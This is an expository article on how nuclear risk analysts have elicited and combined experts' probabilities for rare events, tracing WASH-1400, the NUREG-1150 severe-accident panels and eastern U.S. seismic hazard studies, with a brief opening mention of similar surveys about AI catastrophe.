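# Expert Elicitation of Rare-Event Probabilities: Nuclear Risk Assessment and Its Use for AI Catastrophe

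## Why nuclear risk assessment needs experts' probabilities

Expert elicitation is a formal, documented procedure for obtaining experts' judgments, usually as probability distributions. Analysts use it when a decision depends on a quantity that nobody can measure in time, such as the chance that a reactor's containment building bursts in an accident, or that a volcano breaks through a buried waste repository within 10,000 years. Nuclear engineers and their regulators have used it since the 1980s for events that have rarely or never happened. More recently, researchers have asked experts similar questions about catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence (AI), for which there are no past cases. Whether the nuclear experience supports those answers depends on what elicitation did for nuclear analysts and how well it did it.

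### Event trees and the missing number

The use of expert elicitation in nuclear risk assessment grew out of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which splits an accident into component events, gives each a probability, and combines these into an overall risk. PRA uses two kinds of diagram: event trees, which start with one mishap and follow its possible consequences, and fault trees, which start with a failure and trace back through everything that could have caused it.

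In a hypothetical example, a plant loses its outside electricity supply once in ten years, a frequency of 0.1 per year. Without power, the pumps that cool the reactor core stop.

| What goes wrong next | Probability | Frequency so far, per year | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency diesel generators fail to start | 0.001 | 10⁻⁴ | Test starts at many plants |
| Operators fail to restore power before the core melts | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | Records of power cuts, simulator exercises |
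| The containment breaks under the pressure | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | No comparable event |

Each probability is conditional on the rows above it, so the last 0.1 is the chance that the containment breaks given that the core has already melted. Multiplying down the tree gives a core melt once in 100,000 years and a large release of radioactivity once in a million years. But too few cores have melted inside full-size containments to show how often the containment breaks. Changing the last probability from 0.01 to 0.5 would raise the release frequency fifty-fold, from once in 10 million years to once in 200,000 years.

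Engineers know something about that branch because they understand steel, concrete and steam. *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques* (Winkler, Hora and Baca, 1992), a review for the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes one way to use this knowledge. One panel of experts judges how fast and how high the pressure will rise, and another judges the pressure at which the vessel will fail.

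Counting core melts could not replace the tree, because reactors had not run long enough to show that melts were very rare. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) put commercial experience with the largest reactors at about 300 reactor-years, with no melts. If the true frequency were one melt per 100 reactor-years, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in that time (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). The record therefore ruled out only frequencies above roughly one per 100 reactor-years. Ruling out frequencies above 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year in the same way would take 300,000 reactor-years without a melt.

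Analysts also rely on judgment for branches that look well documented. Suppose each of two diesel generators fails to start 3 times in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, roughly the 0.001 in the table. But if one failure in twenty has a cause that disables both machines, such as contaminated fuel, these shared causes contribute 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015, more than independent double failures do. Analysts call these common cause failures, and they rarely have enough double failures on record to measure how often they happen.

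Analysts also use judgment to decide the structure of a fault tree. Winkler and colleagues recount a European exercise in which eight teams analysed the same backup cooling-water system of a French reactor. At first the highest estimate of its failure probability was 25 times the lowest. After the teams compared their qualitative analyses but kept their own fault trees, the ratio grew to 36. It fell to 9 when they used a common fault tree with separate data, and to nearly 1 when they also used common data, though they could have agreed on a wrong value.

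### WASH-1400 and the Lewis Committee

The first full calculation of this kind for power reactors was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400, after its report number, or the Rasmussen report, after its director, Norman Rasmussen. Its 1957 predecessor gave only an upper bound on the damage from a large accident, because nobody then thought the probability could be estimated. Before the new study began, Stephen Hanauer of the Atomic Energy Commission wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

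Too few pipes had broken at nuclear plants to provide enough data, so the WASH-1400 team took its pipe-break frequencies mainly from oil and gas pipelines, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later explained. Where the team could not borrow data, engineers familiar with the equipment estimated probabilities from experience. These judgments went into the 1975 calculation with the other data, and readers often could not tell them from measurements. In *Expert judgement*, Goossens and Cooke call WASH-1400 the first study to use expert judgment extensively, and date the first structured procedure for eliciting it to a later NRC study, NUREG-1150.

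In July 1977, after two years of controversy over WASH-1400, the NRC appointed a review group of seven under the physicist Harold Lewis. It included past critics and defenders of the study, as well as people who had played no part in the dispute. The Lewis Committee endorsed event trees, fault trees and subjective probabilities. Without subjective probabilities, WASH-1400 could not have reached any quantitative conclusions. Lewis and colleagues argued that an opinion can be accurate. Their example was the racetrack, where the final odds express the opinions of handicappers and bettors and match the results remarkably well over the long run.

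The committee attached conditions, though. The engineers had judged individual steps with which they had experience, and no one had supplied a subjective probability for core melt as a whole. The committee saw a danger of really major error only where there was no experience at all, such as with the bursting of the reactor's pressure vessel. It wanted analysts to flag such cases and treat any result that depended on them with extra caution. WASH-1400 had not labelled its numbers this way, and the committee found its mixture of measured, modelled and judged numbers "quite annoying to the reader".

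Its harshest words concerned common cause failure. The WASH-1400 team wanted the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which shut down the chain reaction, would all fail together. A single rod failed with probability 10⁻⁴. As a lower bound the team assumed independence, which gives (10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹². As an upper bound it assumed that in 1 percent of the cases where one rod fails, all three do, which gives 10⁻⁶. It then multiplied the bounds and took the square root:

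√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

This is a geometric mean, which makes sense only if the truth lies symmetrically between the bounds on a logarithmic scale. The committee saw no reason to believe that, and thought the lower bound absurd. An ordinary average of the same two bounds is 5 × 10⁻⁷, which the committee rounded to 10⁻⁶. They wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They preferred a later estimate by NRC staff, which was based on a real failure: a test in Germany had revealed a shutdown system that did not work. One such failure in 659 reactor-years implied about 6 × 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, four to five times the WASH-1400 figure. Where data were too sparse even for this method, the committee advised analysts to give bounds without a single best estimate.

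Lewis and colleagues could not say whether WASH-1400's core melt probability was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bands were too narrow. The bands allowed for an error of a factor of 5 either way, and the committee did not offer a replacement. Hardly anyone defended them. Lewis said in a television broadcast, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that he thought Rasmussen agreed the bands were too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a more sympathetic assessment, found that the study had most likely overstated the risk, by a factor of 12, but also that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

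Practice improved slowly. *Methods for the elicitation and use of expert opinion in risk assessment*, by the consulting firm Pickard, Lowe and Garrick, critically reviewed five areas of PRA work, from component failures to earthquakes. It found that most applications still relied on the common sense of the experts involved, which was not always an adequate guide. It also found evidence that expert opinion can work well in practical settings.

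### What an expert's probability means

When an engineer gives the containment a 10 percent chance of breaking, she is stating a subjective probability, a degree of belief given what she knows, rather than a frequency. Winkler and colleagues show how to measure such a probability with bets. A meteorologist chooses between winning $100 if it rains tomorrow and winning $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 white balls. If she picks the urn, her probability of rain is below 0.5. An analyst then changes the mix of balls until she has no preference between the bets, and the share of red balls at that point is her probability of rain. On this view, there is no "true" probability of a reactor accident, and two experts with different information can disagree without either being mistaken.

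Expert elicitation is appropriate when relevant theories and measurements exist but the quantity itself is impractical to measure. For example, scientists can measure how a toxic plume spreads 1 km from its source, but they need judgment to estimate how it spreads at 50 km. Goossens and Cooke point out that nobody polls experts on the speed of light, because physicists have measured it, or on the existence of god, because no one has the relevant expertise.

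Risk analysts separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is variability that analysts model as chance, such as whether a generator with a known failure rate will start tonight. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. Uncertainty about the pressure at which a particular containment will fail is mostly epistemic, because the building has a definite strength that nobody knows. Elicitation mainly captures epistemic uncertainty. Experts usually give quantiles, because a single best guess would not show how uncertain they are. A quantile is a value that the unknown quantity has a stated probability of falling below. For example, an expert might give a 5 percent chance that the failure pressure is below 6 bar, a 50 percent chance that it is below 9 and a 95 percent chance that it is below 13. Her 90 percent range is then 6 to 13 bar.

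Anyone can write down such a range, but it may not be well calibrated. Calibration is how closely an expert's stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert's 90 percent ranges contain the true value about nine times in ten.

### How often experts' ranges hold the truth

The best results come from weather forecasters. In a study of 17,514 rain forecasts by professionals in Chicago, summarised by Winkler and colleagues, the stated probabilities matched the observed frequencies almost perfectly. Space engineers did much worse. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, asked ten of them to give ranges for eight reliability figures whose true values he could look up but they could not. About 8 of the 80 ranges should have missed the true value, but 35 did.

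Other results in the review fall between these. All eleven specialists in how pollutants disperse in air failed a statistical test of perfect calibration, though Cooke cautioned that the test was too severe because the questions were related. Three of four specialists in how pollutants settle on the ground passed. The experts' average for repair times at nuclear plants was within a factor of four of the recorded average in eleven of twelve cases, but they consistently underestimated how much repair times varied from plant to plant. Even physicists measuring the speed of light between 1875 and 1958 tended to report error margins that later measurements showed to be too small.

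Experts are commonly overconfident when they estimate probabilities, and give ranges that are too narrow. Weather forecasters avoid this because they repeat one task, learn the outcome the next day and are rewarded for doing well. *Common Problems in the Elicitation and Analysis of Expert Opinion* (Meyer and Booker, 1990) concludes that feedback improves calibration only when it is immediate, frequent and specific to the task, and that safety assessment can seldom provide such feedback because the outcomes lie in the future. Experts who know a great deal about reactors may therefore still give poor probabilities about them.

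Training improves calibration somewhat. In one experiment, 34 percent of true values fell in the extreme tails of business students' distributions, where almost none should have. After the students got feedback on ten questions, this dropped to 19 percent. Asking people why they might be wrong also helps.

Anchoring makes narrow ranges more likely. People start from a first number and adjust too little away from it, so an expert who names a best guess first tends to set her extremes too close to it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2024 *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* therefore tells interviewers to ask for the extremes first. They then ask the expert to imagine that the truth has turned out 10 or 15 percent beyond her bound, and to explain how that could have happened. If she has a plausible explanation, she moves the bound. The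 guidance presents this order as well supported, but one experiment in the 1992 review found better calibration when people gave the central values first.

Very small probabilities are also hard to judge and to check. In a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) project on valve leaks, experts had to judge failure rates of about 10⁻⁸ per hour after practising on questions with far larger probabilities. In another NRC project, on human error, one expert who had supplied such numbers admitted, "I had no idea what they actually meant". The NRC reported that estimates became more consistent after extra training. But consistent estimates are not necessarily well calibrated, and a probability of one in a million per year is too small to check by waiting to see how often the event happens.

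### Combining five experts

Since experts disagree, analysts who need one number must combine several. The simplest rule is equal weighting, in which each expert counts the same, but it leaves open what kind of average to take. With weights *w* that sum to 1, a linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average of the experts' estimates *p*:

*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

A geometric pool averages the logarithms of the estimates and converts the result back, which amounts to multiplying powers:

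*p*₁^*w*₁ × *p*₂^*w*₂ × … × *p*ₙ^*w*ₙ

Suppose five experts put the annual frequency of some accident at 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. The arithmetic mean is about 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one accident in 5,000 years. The geometric mean, which averages the exponents, is 10⁻⁵, or one accident in 100,000 years. The median, the middle estimate, is also 10⁻⁵. An analyst can therefore report either risk from the same five answers, depending on the method used to combine them.

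| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five as given | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Without the expert at 10⁻³ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| That expert says 10⁻² instead | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One expert at 10⁻⁶ says 10⁻⁹ instead | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

One expert's estimate of 10⁻³ causes the twenty-fold gap between the two means. It makes up 98 percent of the arithmetic sum, and without it the means differ by less than a factor of two. The last row shows that the geometric mean also has a weakness. It limits the effect of a very high estimate but not of a very low one, and a single estimate of zero would make the result zero.

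There is a principled case for the linear pool. If the five figures are rival hypotheses, each with a one in five chance of being right, the expected frequency is their arithmetic mean. But the one in five chance is hard to justify because, as the NRC's guidance warns, the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. The guidance also cites work by Stephen Hora, who found that geometric pooling performs best when experts are independent and well calibrated, and does less well relative to equal-weight linear pooling as they become more alike or less well calibrated. Experts on rare accidents tend to share training, data and computer models, which counts against the geometric pool. But one expert's opinion may largely determine the result of a linear pool.

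Before choosing a formula, an analyst would therefore want to know why the fifth expert said 10⁻³. She may have noticed a route to the accident that the others overlooked, or she may have misunderstood the question. In the NRC's human error project, one expert answered a different question even after repeated clarification, and the lead analyst left that judgment out of the combination.

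## The NUREG-1150 expert panels on severe reactor accidents

In the late 1980s the NRC developed a procedure that recorded experts' reasons along with their numbers. It used the procedure in *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), the successor to WASH-1400, known by its report number, NUREG-1150. The study covers five American plants, with pressurized water reactors at Surry, Sequoyah and Zion and boiling water reactors at Peach Bottom and Grand Gulf. For each plant, analysts estimated how often an accident would damage the core, whether the containment would hold, how much radioactivity would escape and how many people it would harm. They also had to show how uncertain the results were, because weak treatment of uncertainty had been a main criticism of WASH-1400.

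### The 1987 draft and its critics

The first draft of NUREG-1150, from February 1987, used expert opinion that the project had gathered informally. Three American peer reviews followed, and most reviewers criticised this part of the work. The project responded by repeating the elicitation from the start. A special committee later looked back on the episode in a report that Taylor sent to the NRC's commissioners (*Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, 1990).

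The new process addressed the Lewis Committee's criticisms of WASH-1400 and the comments of the Kouts Committee, which reviewed the draft in 1987, according to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, a conference paper from the laboratories involved. Hora and Iman (1989), in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, describe its principles, which call for analysts to choose experts with diverse opinions, train them to avoid known biases, document everything and preserve whatever uncertainty the experts express. Almost every part of the draft's method changed. *Analysis of core damage frequency from internal events*, a supporting volume, lists improvements in how experts were selected and trained, how issues were chosen and presented, and how answers were elicited and combined.

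Later accounts differ on the size of the exercise. *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks* (Harper, Breeding and colleagues, 1990), one of the volumes that make up the primary record, lists 31 issues for the five panels that judged how an accident develops once the core is damaged.

| Panel | Issues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In-vessel | 6 | Does a hot pipe break before the reactor vessel does? |
| Containment loads | 7 | How hard does the vessel's failure load the containment at Zion? |
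| Structural response | 8 | At what pressure does the containment at Surry fail? |
| Molten core and concrete | 2 | Does molten core melt through the steel shell at Peach Bottom? |
| Source term | 8 | How much radioactive material does the ice at Sequoyah trap? |

Other experts judged how often accidents would damage the core. The special committee counted seven panels in all. The in-vessel panel had nine members, but only three answered the question about the hot pipe, and five answered one about hydrogen.

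### The ten steps

The project staff began by choosing issues that could substantially change the risk estimate, that specialists were debating, that the draft had handled poorly, or that were very uncertain. The panels could add or remove issues, though limited time discouraged additions. The staff supplied their own judgments on many of the questions the panels did not take up.

The second step was to choose experts, and the project asked laboratories, utilities, manufacturers, consultants and government bodies for nominations. It wanted people who had publications or practical experience and who together held a wide range of views. It also meant to exclude anyone with a stake in the findings but did not fully succeed, since the in-vessel panel included employees of the NRC, which had commissioned the study; Sandia National Laboratories, which directed most of it; and Westinghouse, which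 had designed the three pressurized water reactors.

Each panel then had half a day of probability training. Stephen Hora, who trained the in-vessel panel, covered overconfidence, anchoring and the tendency of dominant personalities to sway a group. The experts practised stating a distribution in two ways, by giving the probability that a quantity lies in an interval and by giving quantiles. They took home a quiz with 16 such tasks and discussed the results the next morning. Most of them were overconfident. The project used the quiz only for teaching and did not correct or weight anyone's later answers for calibration.

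In the fourth step, analysts presented the issues and suggested a way to break each one into smaller questions. They usually left out their own probabilities to avoid anchoring the experts. Harper and colleagues say that breaking up a question makes it easier to answer, makes experts spell out their assumptions, and lets some errors cancel. The experts could change or replace the suggested breakdown.

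The experts then prepared their own analyses, usually over two or three months. The in-vessel panel had five months, from November to April, and some members ran new computer calculations. When the panel met again, its members presented and discussed their work, and some revised their views. They did not have to agree, and each gave his probabilities separately, in a session of about two hours with two interviewers. One interviewer was a specialist in eliciting probabilities, and the other knew the technical issue and how the answer would enter the risk model. The interviewers asked the expert to explain each number and checked that the numbers were consistent.

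The eighth step was to reassemble the parts of each problem and combine the experts' judgments. The project used a linear pool with equal weights. For each possible value, it averaged the experts' probabilities that the quantity would be at or below that value. This was difficult because some experts had divided the problem into different cases. If an expert had not covered a case needed for the risk model, or a similar one, the staff used the average of the other experts' judgments. They knew that this understated the disagreement, and did it as little as possible.

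Finally, the experts reviewed the written accounts of their sessions. A few never replied, and the staff took their silence as approval. The project published the accounts with a list of the experts' names, but identified individual answers only by letter. It also filmed the discussions.

Harper and colleagues wanted the pooled distribution to show the range of plausible views rather than a best estimate, and they warned that the true risk could still lie outside that range.

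### Whether a pipe breaks before the vessel

In a pressurized water reactor, large pipes called hot legs carry heated water from the reactor vessel to the steam generators. A narrower surge line connects one hot leg to the pressurizer, the tank that controls the system's pressure. If the plant loses all electrical power, the core may begin to melt while the system is still at about 170 bar. If the molten core then breaks through the bottom of the vessel at that pressure, it sprays into the containment building and heats the air inside, possibly enough to burst the building.

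But gas from the core also heats the pipes. If a hot leg or the surge line softens and breaks first, the pressure can drop below about 14 bar before the vessel fails, which is too low for the spray to threaten the containment. So the panel had to judge whether a pipe or the vessel would fail first.

Harper and colleagues describe three cases. In the first, the steam generators have boiled dry and nothing has leaked, so the pressure stays high. In the second, the seals of the coolant pumps leak early. In the third, the seals leak but the steam generators still have water. The experts thought a hot leg failure so unlikely in the third case that they gave no distributions for it.

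For the first case, Expert A split the question in two: how hot would the pipe get, and how likely was it to fail at that temperature? He relied mostly on computer simulations of Surry that he had run himself. Some of his answers were:

| Pipe temperature, for at least six minutes | Probability that it gets no hotter | Probability of failure at this temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 900 K | 0.10 | 0 |
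| 1,000 K | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1,200 K | 0.50 | 1.00 |

There was thus a 50 percent chance that the pipe would pass 1,200 K and certainly fail. There was a 30 percent chance that it would peak between 1,000 and 1,200 K, where his failure probabilities average about 0.85, and a 10 percent chance of a peak between 900 and 1,000 K, where they average about 0.18. Below 900 K the pipe would survive. Altogether this gives

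0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.18 ≈ 0.77

Before working through the pieces, he had estimated the overall probability at 67 to 75 percent. The two methods agreed fairly well, though he had used the same simulations for both.

Expert B estimated how long the vessel would last after the core lost its water, how long the surge line would meanwhile stay hot enough to creep, or slowly stretch, and how long it could survive at that temperature. His median estimate was that if the vessel lasted 120 minutes, the surge line would spend 20 minutes above 1,100 K, and he thought it would probably fail after about 6 of those minutes. If the vessel failed within 100 minutes, the surge line would hardly have time to get hot enough. Combining these estimates gave a 65 percent chance that the surge line would break before the vessel.

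Expert B first set the critical temperature at 1,200 K, a figure from the project's issue paper. He lowered it to 1,100 K after Expert A argued in the discussion that pipes would fail at 1,000 K. Expert B therefore gained useful information from the meeting, but the two experts' answers became less independent.

Expert C distinguished seven possible outcomes by how much of the zirconium around the fuel would react with steam, a reaction that gives off heat, and how long the vessel would last after the core collapsed into its base. His median probability of pipe failure ranged from 0.75, with little reaction and a quick vessel failure, to 0.99, with a strong reaction or a slow vessel failure. He based the likelihood of each outcome on the panel's pooled answers to two other in-vessel questions.

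### Combining the three answers

The experts gave distributions over the failure probability because they were unsure whether the physics made failure inevitable, impossible or something in between. Expert B thought failure had to be either inevitable or impossible. The means below are calculated by joining the published points of each distribution with straight lines.

| | Chance that the pipe never fails first | Chance that it always does | Mean probability of failing first |
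|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10% | 50% | 77% |
| Expert B | 35% | 65% | 65% |
| Expert C | 0% | 20% | 87% |
| Pooled | 14% | 44% | 76% |

For example, the three experts gave chances of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.05 that the failure probability was no more than one half. These average 0.20, but the published figure is 0.21 because the staff pooled the answers by random sampling, with each expert represented equally often. They did this to keep the link between Expert C's answer and the amount of hydrogen, which comes from the same zirconium reaction. But the correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.06 in the pool because the other two experts had not used that link.

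Harper and colleagues state that the probability of a hot leg failure is "approximately 99%". That is the median of the pooled distribution, and the mean is about 76 percent. The difference matters for the risk to the containment because the probability that the hot leg does not fail first is about 1 percent using the median and 24 percent using the mean.

When the pump seals leaked early, the experts thought a pipe failure much less likely. Expert A saw a 50 percent chance that it could never happen, Expert B gave it a probability of 0.3 percent, and Expert C ruled it out. In the pooled distribution, there was an 83 percent chance that the pipe would never fail first. The three answers were based on less evidence than three independent answers would be, because Expert A relied on a single simulation and Expert B had no other information. Without that simulation, Expert B would have thought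 a failure more likely.

### From the panel to the risk estimate

The analysts next ran the whole risk calculation many times, each time drawing one value from every uncertain input, including the pooled hot leg distribution. They used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each distribution into slices of equal probability and draws once from each slice, so that a limited number of runs covers the full range. In this kind of blackout, the pipe always broke first in runs where the hot leg value was 1 and never in runs where it was 0. The value entered an event tree of about 100 questions that followed the accident from core damage to the state of the containment. The spread of results across the runs gave the uncertainty in the risk.

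The NRC's *Issues Important to Quantification of Risk*, an appendix to the main study, tests how much the hot leg judgment mattered. It repeats the calculation for slowly developing blackouts at Surry, assuming that heat could not break the pipes or the thin tubes in the steam generators.

| Pressure just before the vessel fails | With heat-induced breaks | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| About 170 bar | 6% | 25% |
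| 70 to 100 bar | 10% | 10% |
| 14 to 40 bar | 19% | 19% |
| Below 14 bar | 65% | 46% |

The share of accidents at full pressure quadrupled, but the probability that the containment would rupture stayed at about 1 percent because, in the analysis, Surry's containment survived most high-pressure sprays. Even a large error in the hot leg judgment would therefore hardly have changed the chance of a rupture at Surry. That conclusion depended on other panels' judgments about how high the pressure would rise and how much the building could withstand.

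### When the average hid a disagreement

Three experts also estimated the probability that a steam generator tube would break first. Two thought this almost impossible and gave probabilities no higher than 0.05 percent. The third accounted for flaws the tubes might already have, and his median was about 3 percent. The pooled median was only about 0.01 percent, but the pooled mean was about 1.4 percent, almost entirely because of his estimate. Whether his estimate distorted the mean or made it a useful warning depends on whether he was right about the flaws.

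Experts disagreed more sharply about Peach Bottom. Six of them judged whether molten core would spread across the floor of the drywell, the inner part of the containment, and melt through its steel shell. They considered 48 combinations of conditions, such as how fast the melt flowed and whether water covered the floor. For many of these combinations, roughly half the panel was nearly certain that the shell would fail and the other half was just as certain that it would not. The average probability of failure ranged from 0.33 to 0.87, depending on the conditions.

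The NRC warned that such an average can be misleading. A probability of 0.5 might mean that all the experts are unsure, or that two confident groups disagree. In the second case, it is most useful to know why they disagree, since an experiment might show which group is right. The experts' reasons were published, so readers could find this out, but anyone who saw only the average would not have known about the disagreement.

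### The results and the special committee's review

Leaving aside earthquakes and fires, the study's mean estimates of core damage frequency were lowest at the two boiling water reactors (4 to 5 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year) and highest at Zion (3.4 × 10⁻⁴, or about once in 3,000 years). Accidents in which Zion lost a certain supply of cooling water and the seals of its coolant pumps then failed accounted for 85 percent of its total. The owner had already agreed to improve the seals, the water supply and the operating procedures. The study's contractor expected these changes to lower the frequency to about 5 × 10⁻⁵, close to the estimates for Surry and Sequoyah.

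At the three pressurized water reactors, the containment held in most core damage accidents:

| Outcome after core damage | Surry | Sequoyah | Zion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment holds | 81% | 66% | 74% |
| Late failure | 6% | 21% | 24% |
| Early failure | 1% | 7% | 1% |
| Bypass | 12% | 6% | 1% |

In a bypass, radioactivity escapes through connected pipes without the containment failing. Bypasses dominated the risk at Surry and Sequoyah, although they made up a small share of the accidents. Late containment failures contributed little because they released much less radioactivity.

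Herbert Kouts also chaired the special committee that reviewed the second draft, dated June 1989. Its nine members included Norman Rasmussen, who had directed WASH-1400. They recommended that the NRC publish a final version as soon as possible. They thought formal elicitation was better than the usual alternative, in which risk analysts make informal judgments and often document them poorly, and they found the training and documentation valuable. But they considered elicitation less defensible than experiments or well-tested computer models, and doubted that another set of experts would reproduce the results.

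The committee also had more specific complaints. The panels had too many analysts, too few people with practical engineering experience, and more users of data than producers of it. Some experts had to supply several thousand numbers. The event trees were more detailed than anyone's understanding of the physics could justify. The project had sometimes asked for an opinion where it could have done a calculation. For example, experts judged that certain equipment would fail 70 to 80 percent of the time if it got hotter than its rated limit, but no one had analysed how hot it would get.

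The most serious complaint was that the Sandia staff extended the structural panel's judgments to a new case without checking the result with the panel. The panel had judged how the containments would fail if the pressure rose over hours, but the project later needed answers for pressure that rose within seconds. A formal process keeps the final number tied to the expert's reasoning only if the analysts return to the expert when the question changes.

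The committee expected no one to repeat an exercise of this size for several years, because it had been complex and expensive. It thought elicitation on single, narrow questions was more practical.

### Later experiments and calculations

No reactor accident has tested the experts' judgment about the hot leg, so the later evidence comes from simulations. The NRC's State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses, published in 2012, simulated blackouts at Surry with a newer computer code and found that the hot leg would break before the vessel. All three experts had thought a pipe failure more likely than not, and Expert C had been the most confident.

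This support is weaker than it appears, because the experts had also relied on simulations. The NRC noted that they cited only two sources of physical evidence, a set of scale-model experiments and the damaged core at Three Mile Island, and that neither seemed to have influenced them much. The newer code could therefore share some of the older codes' errors. A single outcome, even if known for certain, also could not show whether 76 percent had been a well-calibrated probability.

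In the 1990s, researchers at Sandia and Argonne National Laboratories tested what happens if the vessel does fail at high pressure by blowing molten material into scale models of the Zion and Surry containments. The structures around the vessel caught much of the debris, which limited the rise in pressure. Analysts working for the NRC concluded that this kind of accident was very unlikely to burst large containments like these. That agrees with the low rupture probability NUREG-1150 had found for Surry.

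The panel on the Peach Bottom shell did less well. In the early 1990s an NRC-sponsored team led by Theo Theofanous, an engineer at the University of California, Santa Barbara, concluded that a melt-through was so unlikely as to be physically unreasonable if water covered the drywell floor, and almost certain if the floor was dry. The panel's average probability was lower with water than without it, but it never fell below 0.33 with water or rose above 0.87 without it. If Theofanous's team was right, any expert who was nearly certain of the same outcome in both cases was badly wrong about one of them.

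## Two conflicting earthquake studies and the SSHAC procedure

The committee that reviewed NUREG-1150 doubted that another set of experts would reproduce the study's results. Nobody tested this for reactor accidents, but two organisations had already done something similar for earthquakes in the 1980s, when they separately asked American earth scientists how often strong shaking would strike the same nuclear plants. The answers differed so much that the government and the power industry set up a joint committee to write better rules for using experts.

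### What a seismic hazard analysis computes

A probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates how often the ground at a site will shake harder than a given level. Engineers often measure shaking by its peak acceleration, in units of g, the acceleration of gravity. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, set out the standard calculation. The analyst draws a map of seismic sources, which are faults or areas where earthquakes are equally likely to start at any point. For each source she estimates how many earthquakes of each size occur per year, up to some maximum magnitude. She also needs a ground-motion model, which gives the typical shaking from an earthquake of a given magnitude at a given distance, and the scatter around it. The yearly frequency of shaking above a level *a* is then

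λ(*a*) = Σᵢ νᵢ ∬ P(*A* > *a* | *m*, *r*) fᵢ(*m*) fᵢ(*r*) d*m* d*r*

Here νᵢ is the number of earthquakes per year in source *i* above a threshold such as magnitude 5. The functions fᵢ describe how their magnitudes *m* and distances *r* from the site vary, and P is the chance that such an earthquake produces shaking *A* greater than *a*. The sum runs over all the sources.

A hypothetical site with a single source, where every earthquake starts at the same distance, shows how this works:

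| Magnitude | Earthquakes per year | Chance that one shakes the site above 0.2g | Times per year above 0.2g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | 0.009 | 0.5% | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 to 7 | 0.0009 | 10% | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Above 7 | 0.0001 | 50% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The total is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ per year, or once in 5,400 years. Only a tenth of these earthquakes exceed magnitude 6, but these larger ones cause three quarters of the strong shaking. In the eastern United States, large earthquakes are very rare, so scientists know least about them.

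Repeating the sum for many levels of shaking gives a hazard curve. The curve already includes aleatory uncertainty, such as when the next earthquake will come and how far its shaking will depart from the typical value. Epistemic uncertainty is about which map, rates and ground-motion model are right, and each combination gives a different curve. Analysts therefore compute hundreds or thousands of curves and report their mean and percentiles.

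The mean can lie far above the median. The figures below, for the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, come from Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, a 1994 NRC report.

| Peak acceleration | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.15g | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| About 0.5g | 6.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
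| About 1g | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ |

The mean is about three times the median at 0.15g and ten times the median at 1g. A few high values pull the mean up, as they did with the five experts' arithmetic mean.

### The same plants, two answers

In 1982 the United States Geological Survey advised the NRC to assess the chance of large earthquakes along the eastern seaboard. A large earthquake had struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886, and the Survey had reconsidered whether another could strike there or elsewhere on the coast. The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to study all 69 plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains, and recommended that the industry do its own study for comparison. A consortium of utilities paid the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research organisation, to do that study, which covered 56 of the same sites.

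Livermore questioned its experts individually by questionnaire. Eleven of them drew maps of seismic sources and estimated earthquake rates, and five others supplied ground-motion models. The laboratory then combined each source expert's input with each ground-motion expert's input. EPRI put its earth scientists into six teams, each of which gave a joint answer on the sources, and its own analysts chose and weighted the ground-motion models.

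A panel of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, later compared the two studies. They ranked the sites in roughly the same order of danger, but Livermore's mean frequencies were consistently higher, in some cases by orders of magnitude, and its ranges were wider. According to Budnitz and colleagues, the medians differed much less.

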